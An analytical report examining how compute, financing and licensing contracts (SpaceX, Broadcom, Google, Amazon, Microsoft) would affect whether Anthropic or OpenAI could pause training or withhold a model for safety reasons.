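Assuming an equal split and the earlier dates, Anthropic would pay $1.55 billion a month for three months of the first agreement and five months of the second. This comes to $12.4 billion, about a tenth of the ceiling. December's fee would add $3.1 billion.

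Of that $12.4 billion, $9.3 billion is for the notice periods. Under the original terms, 90 days' notice cost at most about $3.8 billion. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gave that figure as Anthropic's total firm commitment at the time. The notice period is as long as it was in May, but it now costs two and a half times as much because the deal has grown.

The right to cancel would save Anthropic no money during a 90-day pause. Even if both initial periods had ended and Anthropic gave notice on the first day, it would pay for the machines until the last day and then lose them. In a twelve-month pause under the same conditions, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion instead of $37.2 billion.

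However, if Anthropic cancelled an agreement in order to pause, the published terms give it no right to resume that agreement afterward. It would need a new contract at whatever price SpaceX then asked. Anthropic can at least cancel one agreement and keep the other.

Whether cancelling the deal makes sense also depends on the type of pause. In May Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, announced that more capacity was coming, and The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that most of it would go to running Claude for subscribers. If that is still true, cancelling makes more sense if Anthropic withdraws its models than if it stops training. Before cancelling, a lab that stopped training would have to move its customers' work onto the machines it had freed elsewhere.

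### SpaceX can leave too

SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic through Grok, has the same right to cancel as Anthropic. It can give notice from January 2027 under the first agreement and from March under the second. Anthropic would then have 90 days to find other machines or cut back by limiting customers' usage, slowing its training, or both, whether or not it saw any safety reason to slow down.

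The deal covers a large part of the computing capacity Anthropic uses. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, just over half of its computing and infrastructure expense. It does not name the supplier, but the amount nearly matches SpaceX's revenue from Customer B. If SpaceX supplied nearly all of this computing, Anthropic spent about half its computing budget with a competitor that will soon be able to end the deal on 90 days' notice. Short-term computing made up a smaller share of Anthropic's capacity than of its spending, because it costs more.

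Replacement computing capacity may not arrive in time. Anthropic's first large block of AMD chips is due in the first half of 2027, and about 401 megawatts from the data centre company TeraWulf are due in late 2027. In June, Rolfes (2026) estimated in *Anthropic*, an analyst note for the data provider PitchBook, that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, including duplicate capacity and slower service. The monthly fee has since risen to about two and a half times what it was. If the cost of moving rose in proportion, it would now be roughly $7 billion to $12 billion.

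SpaceX could also use the threat of cancellation to raise the price. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested in November that it could cancel the contract and offer a new one at two to three times the current rate, or $6.2 billion to $9.3 billion a month. He expected newly elected Democratic governors to slow data centre construction, leaving Anthropic with little choice. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX's revenue would fall if computing became plentiful and cheap, as IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports.

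Musk is right about the legal terms, but cancellation would not affect the two companies equally. In a shortage, SpaceX can find another tenant more easily than Anthropic can find another few hundred thousand GPUs. In a glut, Anthropic has the stronger position. A lab that paused alone during a shortage could do without the machines for a while, but it would have trouble getting them back.

SpaceX also has reason to stay, because leaving would mean giving up about a third of its revenue, at least until it found new customers. In May the investor Gene Munster estimated an 80% chance that the deal would last two years, and attributed most of the remaining risk to Musk's habit of changing his mind. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reports that Musk has promised not to sabotage Anthropic, but a public promise is much weaker than a contract term.

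If SpaceX forced Anthropic to slow down, AI development as a whole would not necessarily slow. SpaceX told the SEC that it could use the machines for its own models or rent them to others. It could do the same if Anthropic cancelled for safety reasons, and keeping the machines idle instead would cost Anthropic $3.1 billion a month.

### The claimed right to take capacity back

In May Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had kept a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's models acted harmfully towards humanity. If the contract includes this right, it is a safety carve-out that belongs to the supplier, so it would not help Anthropic to pause.

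No published description of the contract confirms this condition. The press release did not mention it, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract included it. Willison and Cape Fear Advisors quote passages on the deal from the companies' filings, which mention only termination on notice. This is weak evidence that the contract lacks the condition, since the passages are short summaries and the agreements are not public.

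Nobody has published a definition of harm or a procedure for deciding whether it has occurred. Willison presumes that Musk would decide. A court would probably expect SpaceX to point to a term in the signed agreement, and a later post on X would not normally add one.

The right would matter most before the spring of 2027, because until then SpaceX can otherwise end the agreements only if Anthropic breaches them. Once the initial periods are over, SpaceX can end them for any reason, including concern about Claude, without proving harm. The right might also let SpaceX take the machines back without waiting 90 days.

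### What short-term capacity costs

Anthropic said in its October filing that short-term computing "typically carries a higher cost per unit". Neither that filing nor the November amendment gives a percentage, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough guess.

Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and, by Cape Fear Advisors' calculation, 58 cents in the third. At the second-quarter ratio, its third-quarter bill would have been about $8.2 billion instead of $9.9 billion. If the entire $1.7 billion difference came from the higher price of short-term capacity, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for capacity that would have cost about $3.3 billion under multi-year contracts, a premium of roughly 50%.

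The true premium could be higher or lower. Anthropic was becoming more efficient, which would have hidden part of the premium. On the other hand, some new machines may not have been fully used, and SpaceX charged a reduced fee in May and June, which made second-quarter costs look low.

A premium of that size makes the right to cancel expensive. Suppose a lab can rent the same machines for three years at $2 billion a month with no exit, or at $3 billion a month with one. The fixed contract costs $72 billion in total. The flexible contract reaches that amount after 24 months, so it is cheaper only if the lab leaves with more than a year remaining. With a 90-day notice period, the lab would have to give notice by about the 21st month. A lab that only wanted to be able to stop for a few months would spend less under the fixed contract.

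That comparison probably overstates the price of the right to cancel, because it attributes the whole premium to it. Anthropic needed a very large amount of capacity within weeks, and a supplier can charge more for speed in a shortage. SpaceX also wanted the right to cancel for itself, so it had less reason to charge Anthropic for it. If only Anthropic could cancel, SpaceX would probably want more money or a longer notice period, because it would bear the risk of an empty data centre without being able to take the machines back or renegotiate the price.

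## Supplier financing tied to Anthropic's revenue and computing capacity

Broadcom, Google and Amazon supply Anthropic with computing capacity and have promised it further financing. The published conditions on that financing concern defaults, revenue and capacity, not pauses. But a pause can lower revenue or slow the arrival of capacity, and then Anthropic has to wait for the money while its rent stays the same.

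| | Broadcom | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original limit | $42bn | $30bn | $20bn |
| Remaining, October 2026 | $42bn | $20bn | $15bn |
| What Anthropic gets | Credit for chip rent | Money for shares or interest-free notes | Money for shares or interest-free notes |
| Main condition | No default that restricts the credit | Revenue targets and third-party computing agreements | Capacity milestones |
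| Deadline | Not reported | December 2030 | 30 months after Anthropic's listing |

### Broadcom's notes

An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Under an agreement effective March 31, 2026, Anthropic can cover that rent with up to $42 billion in notes (written promises to repay a debt). Rijo reports that Broadcom pays out none of this credit in cash, so Anthropic can't use it for salaries or other suppliers. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter.

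The five-year lease commits Anthropic to $125.2 billion, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. That averages about $25 billion a year, or $6.3 billion a quarter. The notes, which can convert into Anthropic shares, could cover about a third of the total. The lease is for Google's TPU chips, and the TPU capacity that Anthropic (2026) announced with Google and Broadcom in April should start to arrive in 2027, so a pause in late 2026 would probably come before most of the rent is due.

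Notes carry 9% interest if Anthropic issues them in normal conditions and 13% if it issues them during a "Breach Period". If Anthropic covered an average quarter's rent with notes and repaid them a year later, the interest would be about $0.58 billion at the normal rate and $0.85 billion at the higher one. The $270 million difference is small for a company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion.

The name implies that a Breach Period starts when Anthropic breaks an obligation, probably under the lease or the notes, though the contract's definition could differ. If this reading is right, a pause would not raise the interest rate as long as Anthropic kept paying rent and meeting its other obligations. A pause could raise the rate if the lease required Anthropic to keep the chips running, but that would be unusual in an equipment lease, since the owner mainly cares about collecting rent and getting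 the equipment back.

A default could cost far more than the extra interest. KSL reports that, according to the prospectus, some missed payments or other failures to perform could make much of the lease debt due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. If this happened after one year of average rent, about $100 billion would remain on the lease. Anthropic might then need a large part of that sum in cash, just as it lost access to the credit meant for rent.

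In April 2026, Anthropic also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more in certain circumstances. Anthropic couldn't freely spend that money during a pause.

Before any default, however, the notes could make a pause easier. Anthropic could cover some of its chip rent with notes and keep its cash for other bills. If the agreement lets it cover whole quarterly payments, $42 billion would last about 20 months at the average rent. At 9% the notes are expensive, so a company with plenty of cash has little reason to use them. They are more useful as a reserve for a long pause, if Anthropic starts using them before it misses a payment.

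### The chip-lease vehicles

Outside lenders have also financed chips for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion deal that uses a special purpose vehicle, a company set up for a single transaction. The vehicle borrows from investors, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt with interest.

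The investors lent $30 billion in two senior portions, which Broadcom supports and the vehicle must repay first. The larger portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion has no support from Broadcom and pays 8.5%. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it must then cover what the senior investors are still owed. Broadcom puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

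Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a second, larger deal, in which a new vehicle will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom again supports the senior part of the debt.

The lenders have no evident reason to object to a pause while Anthropic pays the rent, even if the chips are idle. If Anthropic needed to postpone a payment, it might find them harder to persuade than Amazon or Google, which may accept late rent to protect the value of their Anthropic shares. A lender that holds only the vehicle's debt gains nothing from Anthropic's later growth. Several groups of lenders might also have to agree to the delay, and the senior investors could prefer to rely on Broadcom.

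The racks arrive gradually, and Epoch AI expects the lenders to release the money for the first vehicle in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. The rent probably grows as the racks arrive, so a pause in 2028 would leave more leased equipment idle than one in early 2027. Broadcom told its investors that use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". That looks like a risk warning and doesn't suggest that Anthropic can refuse racks whenever its sales are weak.

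Google provides similar support for data centre buildings. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres that the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. If Fluidstack defaults at one of them, Lake Mariner in New York, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease.

A pause long enough to bankrupt Anthropic could therefore put its chips under Broadcom's control and some of its data centres under Google's. Google trains its own frontier models and could bring those data centres back into use. If the whole industry had paused, fewer companies would buy used chips, and Broadcom's loss would probably be closer to the $29 billion maximum.

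### Google's revenue targets

Two reports from the same week in October differ on how much more Google has promised. Rijo gives $30 billion, based on the contract that Anthropic filed, while Zinner gives $20 billion, based on Anthropic's description in the S-1.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had already received $10 billion of the original $30 billion. Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May included $15 billion that large cloud companies had previously committed (Smalera, *Anthropic's S-1*, 2026). Amazon supplied $5 billion of this. If Google supplied the other $10 billion, its remaining commitment fell from $30 billion to $20 billion. Amazon's purchase reduced its facility in the same way, from $20 billion to $15 billion, according to Amazon's accounts (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*, 2026).

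The $20 billion figure for the remaining financing is probably also out of date. Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's public offering, and any purchase would reduce that figure. Google and AMD together bought $12.5 billion of shares in November. If Google used its whole option, about $10 billion of the financing is left.

Anthropic can request this money until December 2030. Access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months and partly on conditions under certain computing agreements with other companies. If revenue falls short of the targets, Google can defer the funding tied to them but doesn't have to, so it may have to decide whether to help a competitor that has paused.

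Under the second condition, a problem with one supplier could affect financing from another. If the condition covers the Broadcom lease, for example, a dispute over chip rent could delay Google's money even if Anthropic's revenue were well above target.

### Amazon's capacity milestones

Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps. Zinner writes that Anthropic must meet capacity milestones under its commercial agreements with Amazon. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, instead describes these milestones as deliveries of computing that Amazon must make, based on Amazon's first-quarter report.

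If the milestones measure what Amazon delivers, withholding a model has no effect on them, and neither does stopping training as long as Anthropic keeps accepting machines. If the milestones measure how much capacity Anthropic orders or uses, stopping training could delay the next $5 billion.

In both cases, asking for slower deliveries would postpone Amazon's investment. A lab that has stopped training might want slower deliveries because it doesn't need more machines, but Anthropic might save nothing, since it owes Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 anyway. Amazon's offer to invest also expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, around May 2029, so a one-year delay to deliveries could push the last step past that date.

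Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they mature, Amazon can recover the money by reducing payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. That could cause cash problems for Anthropic during a pause, because cloud marketplaces such as Amazon's brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. However, Amazon valued the loans at $146.2 billion in September because they can convert into shares. It would have little reason to accept $6.2 billion for them if it could still convert or sell them.

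### From a withheld model to unpaid rent

The financing could turn a delayed release into a cash problem as follows:

1. Anthropic withholds a new model for safety reasons. Customers keep using the older models, but sales stop growing.
2. Revenue over the preceding twelve months falls below Google's target.
3. Google defers its remaining funding, probably about $10 billion.
4. Chip rent still falls due, at an average of $6.3 billion a quarter under the Broadcom lease alone.
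5. Anthropic pays from its reserves or issues notes to Broadcom. If it can do neither, it defaults, and much of the remaining rent may become due at once.

Anthropic redacted the revenue targets, so it is uncertain whether revenue would fall below them. But the effect of a pause on trailing revenue is easy to estimate. Anthropic earned a reported $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about $11.5 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. The first column below assumes that quarterly revenue keeps rising by $5.4 billion, as it did between the second and third quarters. The second column assumes that it stays at the third-quarter level, and the last assumes the same but with no sales from January to March 2027.

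| Revenue over the preceding twelve months | Growth continues | Growth stops | Growth stops, and no sales for one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | $56bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| March 31, 2027 | $79bn | $62bn | $45bn |
| June 30, 2027 | $100bn | $68bn | $51bn |

Trailing revenue keeps rising for nine months after growth stops, because the weaker quarters of early 2026 drop out of the total. If Google's target for June 2027 were $60 billion, Anthropic could go without growth from September and still meet it, but would miss it if it also stopped selling for a quarter. If the target were $80 billion, Anthropic would miss it in both cases.

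The quarter without sales would stay in the total for a year. A 90-day withdrawal of all models could therefore delay Google's money for much longer than 90 days, even if every customer came back immediately afterward.

Anthropic told investors in October that it had historically exceeded the revenue targets. This is somewhat reassuring, but its revenue had more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so it would have beaten almost any target the two companies considered realistic in March. Later targets may be higher. The statement therefore doesn't show how large the margin would be in a year with a pause.

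Deferring $10 billion would matter little at present, because it is about 4% of the roughly $249 billion that Anthropic had after its share sale. If Amazon's $15 billion were also delayed, the delayed money would come to about 10% of that amount.

The deferral would hurt Anthropic more if it had spent most of its reserves. At the average rate of payment it expects up to 2030, $10 billion would last only about a month. Anthropic would also have trouble replacing the money, because the drop in revenue that let Google defer would deter other investors.

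Revenue targets can also influence Anthropic's decisions before it misses one. Suppose Anthropic expects to pass a target by $2 billion if it releases a model in March, but to miss it if it waits until June to run more tests. The $10 billion of financing tied to the target then gives its managers an extra reason to release in March. With today's reserves, this reason is probably weak compared with the fear of losing customers to a rival, but it could be strong if reserves were low.

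### Large stakes without votes

Amazon and Google have little formal power to stop a pause through their shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. Strategic business partners hold most of these shares. Anthropic's founders and a trust control who sits on its board.

The agreements also cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap. The investors' lack of voting rights therefore protects Anthropic's independence more than the caps do. After the share sale, Amazon held 14.6%, above its cap. Either Amazon had waived the cap or the figure includes shares that its loans could convert into. The caps also don't prevent Anthropic from drawing the promised money, because any amount that can't convert into shares remains an interest-free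 note.

Amazon valued its position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If a pause lowered that value by 10%, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper, more than twice the average annual minimum that Anthropic pays it for computing. Amazon would therefore have a reason to argue against the pause, even as an investor without votes.

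Amazon and Google could sell their shares if they disliked the decision to pause. Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a sale would create new voters. These voters wouldn't control Anthropic, but a large sale could lower the share price and make it more expensive to raise money during the pause.

Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, which also makes their relationships with Anthropic harder to see. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic identifies its principal holders and related persons by their voting securities. The two companies' stakes therefore don't appear in the sections of the prospectus where investors would normally look for them.

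### OpenAI

OpenAI may come to use the same kind of chip lease. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe Anthropic's first vehicle as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment. They intend the platform to serve several labs, including OpenAI, through 2028. Under a similar lease, OpenAI would still owe fixed rent if it stopped training, but lower revenue would not by itself be a default.

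OpenAI also depends heavily on a supplier that owns part of it. Microsoft received about half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025, according to audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and Cape Fear Advisors summarises. Neither the platform nor these payments are a confirmed investment in OpenAI that depends on milestones, so they don't show that a pause would cost OpenAI promised funding, as it could cost Anthropic.

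## Microsoft's licence and exclusivity terms with OpenAI

Microsoft supplies OpenAI with computing power, owns part of the company, and holds a licence to its models. Unlike a chip lease, a licence may allow a licensee that has a copy of a model and the right to use it to keep using it after OpenAI stops offering it to its own customers.

Most of what the public knows about the licence comes from short joint announcements. The main exception is the original 2019 contract, a 36-page document that became a trial exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

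### The terms in 2019, 2025 and 2026

Several of the terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most valuable work better than people. The first column combines the 2019 contract with the 2021 and 2023 investments, whose terms the companies never published in full.

| | 2019 to 2023 | October 28, 2025 | April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could sell OpenAI's models | OpenAI and Microsoft, with Microsoft as exclusive cloud provider | OpenAI and Microsoft, with API access mostly limited to Azure until AGI | OpenAI through any cloud, and Microsoft |
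| What Microsoft could use | Technology from before AGI, reportedly through 2030 | Models and products through 2032, even after AGI; research methods until verified AGI or through 2030 | Models and products through 2032, no longer exclusively |
| Revenue sharing | End date not published | Until a panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |
| Effect of an AGI declaration | Microsoft loses later models | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and research rights end once a panel agrees | None on revenue sharing; no announced effect on the licence |

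GeekWire, citing court filings, reports that Microsoft's first $1 billion bought exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence. OpenAI could still sell its models itself. By October 2020, Microsoft had also obtained an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Musk in a message that Microsoft had received "a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products" and that OpenAI remained free to release its own work, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Altman did not mention any power to make Microsoft stop using its copy.

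The 2019 deal also gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions". According to an internal OpenAI memo from that June, these included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. The examples GeekWire reported don't include releasing or withholding a model, so Microsoft probably could not veto a pause directly.

Microsoft could hold up OpenAI's funding, even though a Microsoft executive testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI. In 2025, a financing round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing a restructuring by the end of the year, and the restructuring needed Microsoft's approval. It is unclear whether Microsoft kept any approval right after the restructuring.

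Microsoft also had influence because OpenAI hoped it would invest again. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the most-cited goal inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman called the goal important for keeping Microsoft's investment, and the next round was worth as much as $10 billion. The goal seems to have rested on conversations, unlike Google's revenue targets for Anthropic, which are in a contract. A long pause in 2022 could still have cost OpenAI the new investment.

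The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's licence and gave OpenAI more freedom to choose its cloud suppliers, though OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI at about $135 billion.

The exclusivity terms lasted only six more months. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon and published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that nothing in their relationship had changed (OpenAI, 2026). Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests. But Microsoft worried that OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon would break the Azure contract, according to reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, negotiated new terms over a few weeks, and the companies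 announced them on April 27.

That renegotiation took a few weeks, which is a rough guide to how long OpenAI might need to change the terms for a pause. That is fast enough for a year-long stop to training, but too slow for a deployed model that is already causing harm. In April, OpenAI could also offer to give up the share of revenue that Microsoft paid it. It might have less to offer while its sales were falling.

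Now that exclusivity has ended, OpenAI can reach customers through other clouds if it falls out with Microsoft over a delay. But each new distributor may have its own contract and customers. To withdraw a model completely, OpenAI will have to persuade every distributor to stop offering it, whereas before it mainly had to persuade Microsoft.

In a January 2025 report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, US Federal Trade Commission staff warned that such deals could make it more expensive for developers to switch clouds. The deals could also give cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that others lack. The second concern matters more for a pause, because a partner that knows how the models work needs less help to keep working on them without the developer.

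### The AGI clause

When OpenAI announced the partnership in 2019, it planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", close to the wording of OpenAI's charter. If OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that the company had built AGI, Microsoft would lose access to future models. Accounts differ on whether Microsoft would also lose rights to the models it already had. GeekWire mentions only future models, whereas *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) says all of Microsoft's commercial rights would become void.

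The clause was a kind of safety exception that let a board with no duty to maximise profit withhold the most powerful systems from an investor. OpenAI had similarly told investors in a 2018 term sheet that its principles came before any obligation to earn a profit.

But the clause was badly suited to a pause. AGI is a measure of general ability, and a model can be dangerous long before it reaches AGI. A model that helped people make biological weapons but could not do most office work would not have met the definition. The board also could not have used the clause to suspend the licence to one model for 90 days while the company ran tests. It would have had to declare that the company had achieved AGI, which would have permanently changed the terms with its largest investor.

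The clause was more useful in negotiations. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that people saw this power as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. Apart from that risk, Microsoft could count on OpenAI's technology through 2030, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati).

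A later agreement reportedly reduced the risk by adding a financial test. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under documents OpenAI gave to investors, AGI would be reached when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison dates the agreement to 2023. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the profit test was added to the comparison with human work, so a system would have to pass both. The 2019 definition in the trial exhibit has no profit figure, which is consistent with the companies having added it later.

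A Microsoft board memo from January 2023, in evidence at the trial, helps explain the figure of roughly $100 billion. The memo set a target return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment, California Insider reports, so Microsoft's target made up most of the $100 billion. In effect, the test protected Microsoft's access until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft almost everything it was owed.

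Under the memo, the target would also grow by 20% a year from 2025 until Microsoft received the money. Four increases would raise $92 billion to about $191 billion, before inflation. If the AGI test rose with the target, it would have become harder to meet each year. The reported test required only the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have argued that a forecast was enough. Either way, the board's judgement about a dangerous technology had come to depend partly on disputable estimates of future earnings.

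In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so OpenAI's board no longer had the final decision. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give it a deadline.

The panel probably made a false declaration less likely, but the change to the consequences of a declaration was more important. Even if the panel verified one, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032. Verification would end only OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to research methods.

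The April 2026 announcement doesn't mention AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

They are clearly right about the payments, but the phrase appears only in the sentence on revenue sharing, and the October agreement also tied other terms to AGI. Verification that OpenAI had reached AGI was one of two events that could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, and a declaration of AGI would have lifted a limit on how Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself. The April announcement doesn't address either term, so the panel may still have a role in them.

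OpenAI lost little in practice when the AGI clause was removed, since by then declaring AGI could no longer end Microsoft's access to the models. But the agreement now has no publicly known trigger that would end that access for reasons of principle. The removal also helps safety in one way, by letting both companies assess models more honestly. When billions of dollars depend on whether a system counts as AGI, OpenAI has a reason to exaggerate the system's abilities and Microsoft has a reason to play them down.

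### If OpenAI withholds a model

Suppose OpenAI trains a model for ChatGPT, finds in late testing that it is very good at cyberattacks, and decides not to release it. Whether Microsoft could still deploy the model depends on what the licence covers, whether Microsoft has a copy, and what conditions are in the full contract. The published terms do not fully answer any of these questions.

Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's "models and products" through 2032, and neither announcement limits those rights to released models. Microsoft could therefore argue that the licence covers a model as soon as it exists.

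OpenAI's best reply would be that the October 2025 terms class "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research IP (intellectual property), a separate category that otherwise consists of confidential development methods. If the cyberattack model belongs there, Microsoft's rights to it end in 2030 at the latest, two years before its rights to ordinary models expire.

Until then, Microsoft would still have some rights to the model. The announcement does not specify what Microsoft may do with research IP. A right to confidential methods sounds more like permission to learn from and build on them than to sell a finished model, but this is an inference. It is also unclear whose intention determines the model's category, and at what point. OpenAI meant to release the model when it began training and changed its mind later, so if the original intention decides, the model remains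 an ordinary one.

A right to use a model has little value without the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Microsoft had its own copy of GPT-3, but the companies have not published when OpenAI must hand over a new model, or whether it must do so before release. If OpenAI refused, Microsoft might have to ask a court to order delivery, arguing that money is inadequate because no other supplier sells the same model. A judge might be reluctant to agree, and the dispute could take months. OpenAI would have the advantage during that time if it held the only copy.

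Microsoft is in a stronger position if OpenAI withdraws a model already in use. A released model is plainly among the "models and products" in the licence, and Microsoft may already be running it for its own customers. The announcements don't mention any right for OpenAI to recall it, and an owner generally can't cancel a paid licence at will unless the contract allows it. OpenAI could shut the model down in ChatGPT, but businesses might then buy it from Microsoft.

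Similarly, if OpenAI limits a model to vetted security researchers, the restriction protects the public only if Microsoft vets its customers too. The full contract may require this, perhaps through a usage policy that binds both companies, but no such term is public.

Microsoft could also keep training models if OpenAI stopped. Since October 2025 it has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone declares AGI, its models must stay within limits on computing power. Microsoft described those limits as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today", so they would not have stopped it from using OpenAI's methods to train a model somewhat larger than the leading ones of 2025.

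The one explicit safety condition in the October announcement is that Microsoft's rights extend to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not explain who decides what is appropriate, so the published wording would not resolve a disagreement in which Microsoft believed its filters were good enough and OpenAI believed no filters would be. The condition also covers only the most advanced models, and it requires guardrails rather than a delay. The April announcement omits the phrase. Since that announcement describes an amendment, the condition may still apply, but the public can't confirm that.

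OpenAI's own safety oversight may not extend to Microsoft. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) on the role of its Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit that oversees the company. The committee oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models at "the Corporation and its controlled affiliates". OpenAI doesn't control Microsoft, so a committee decision to hold back a model would bind Microsoft only if the licence provided for it. A government request addressed to OpenAI would not automatically cover Microsoft either, although an order about the model itself could.

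### Whether Microsoft would want to continue

Microsoft might respect a pause even if it had the right to ignore one. It would face bad publicity and possible lawsuits if it deployed a model that its own developer had called unsafe. Its 27% stake in OpenAI also gives it a substantial reason to cooperate. If Microsoft made $1 billion in profit by continuing to sell a withdrawn model, it would lose that much on its stake if the dispute lowered OpenAI's value by about $3.7 billion. That is less than 1% of the $500 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in October 2025.

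The April amendment, however, makes it slightly more costly for OpenAI to withdraw a model from its own services. Microsoft previously gave OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to The Decoder. Microsoft now keeps all of that revenue, and it might also gain the customers OpenAI lost by withdrawing the model.

A pause would reduce the revenue share that OpenAI pays Microsoft, but a cap on the total may limit Microsoft's loss. OpenAI owes a percentage of its revenue, so its payments under this part of the agreement fall when its sales do, unlike Anthropic's minimum payments to its cloud suppliers. Suppose the share is 10%, and a pause reduces OpenAI's total revenue through 2030 from $600 billion to $550 billion. Without a cap, Microsoft would receive $55 billion instead of $60 billion. With a cap of $50 billion, it would still receive the full $50 billion,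 but later. The companies have not published the cap, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft could object to a pause because it would lower the total it receives.

Microsoft once came close to hiring OpenAI's staff to continue OpenAI's work. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary and publicly offered to hire him and key members of his team. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the team at about $25 billion. The board had not dismissed Altman to pause a model, and he returned within days.

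During the episode, Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology, data centres, and the money to hire people who knew how to use both. If OpenAI's leaders stopped training over their employees' objections, Microsoft could again offer to hire those employees. The contract would then restrain Microsoft only as far as it limited what they could do with OpenAI's technology. Anthropic's cloud suppliers could also hire its staff, but no published term gives them a comparable licence to Claude.

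### "Ship first on Azure"

Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI's products "will ship first on Azure". OpenAI and Microsoft (2026) both published this wording. The promise covers the order in which clouds receive a product but sets no release date, so OpenAI can delay a model everywhere without breaking the promise.

It is harder to tell whether a restricted release counts as shipping. Suppose OpenAI gives a new model to 50 companies that defend power grids and hospitals, and runs it in another provider's data centre. If that counts as shipping, Azure should have received the model first. OpenAI could avoid the problem by running the model on Azure, but "on Azure" could mean either that the model runs on Microsoft's computers or that Microsoft's customers can buy it. Under the second meaning, OpenAI might have to offer the model through Microsoft before running a small trial elsewhere.

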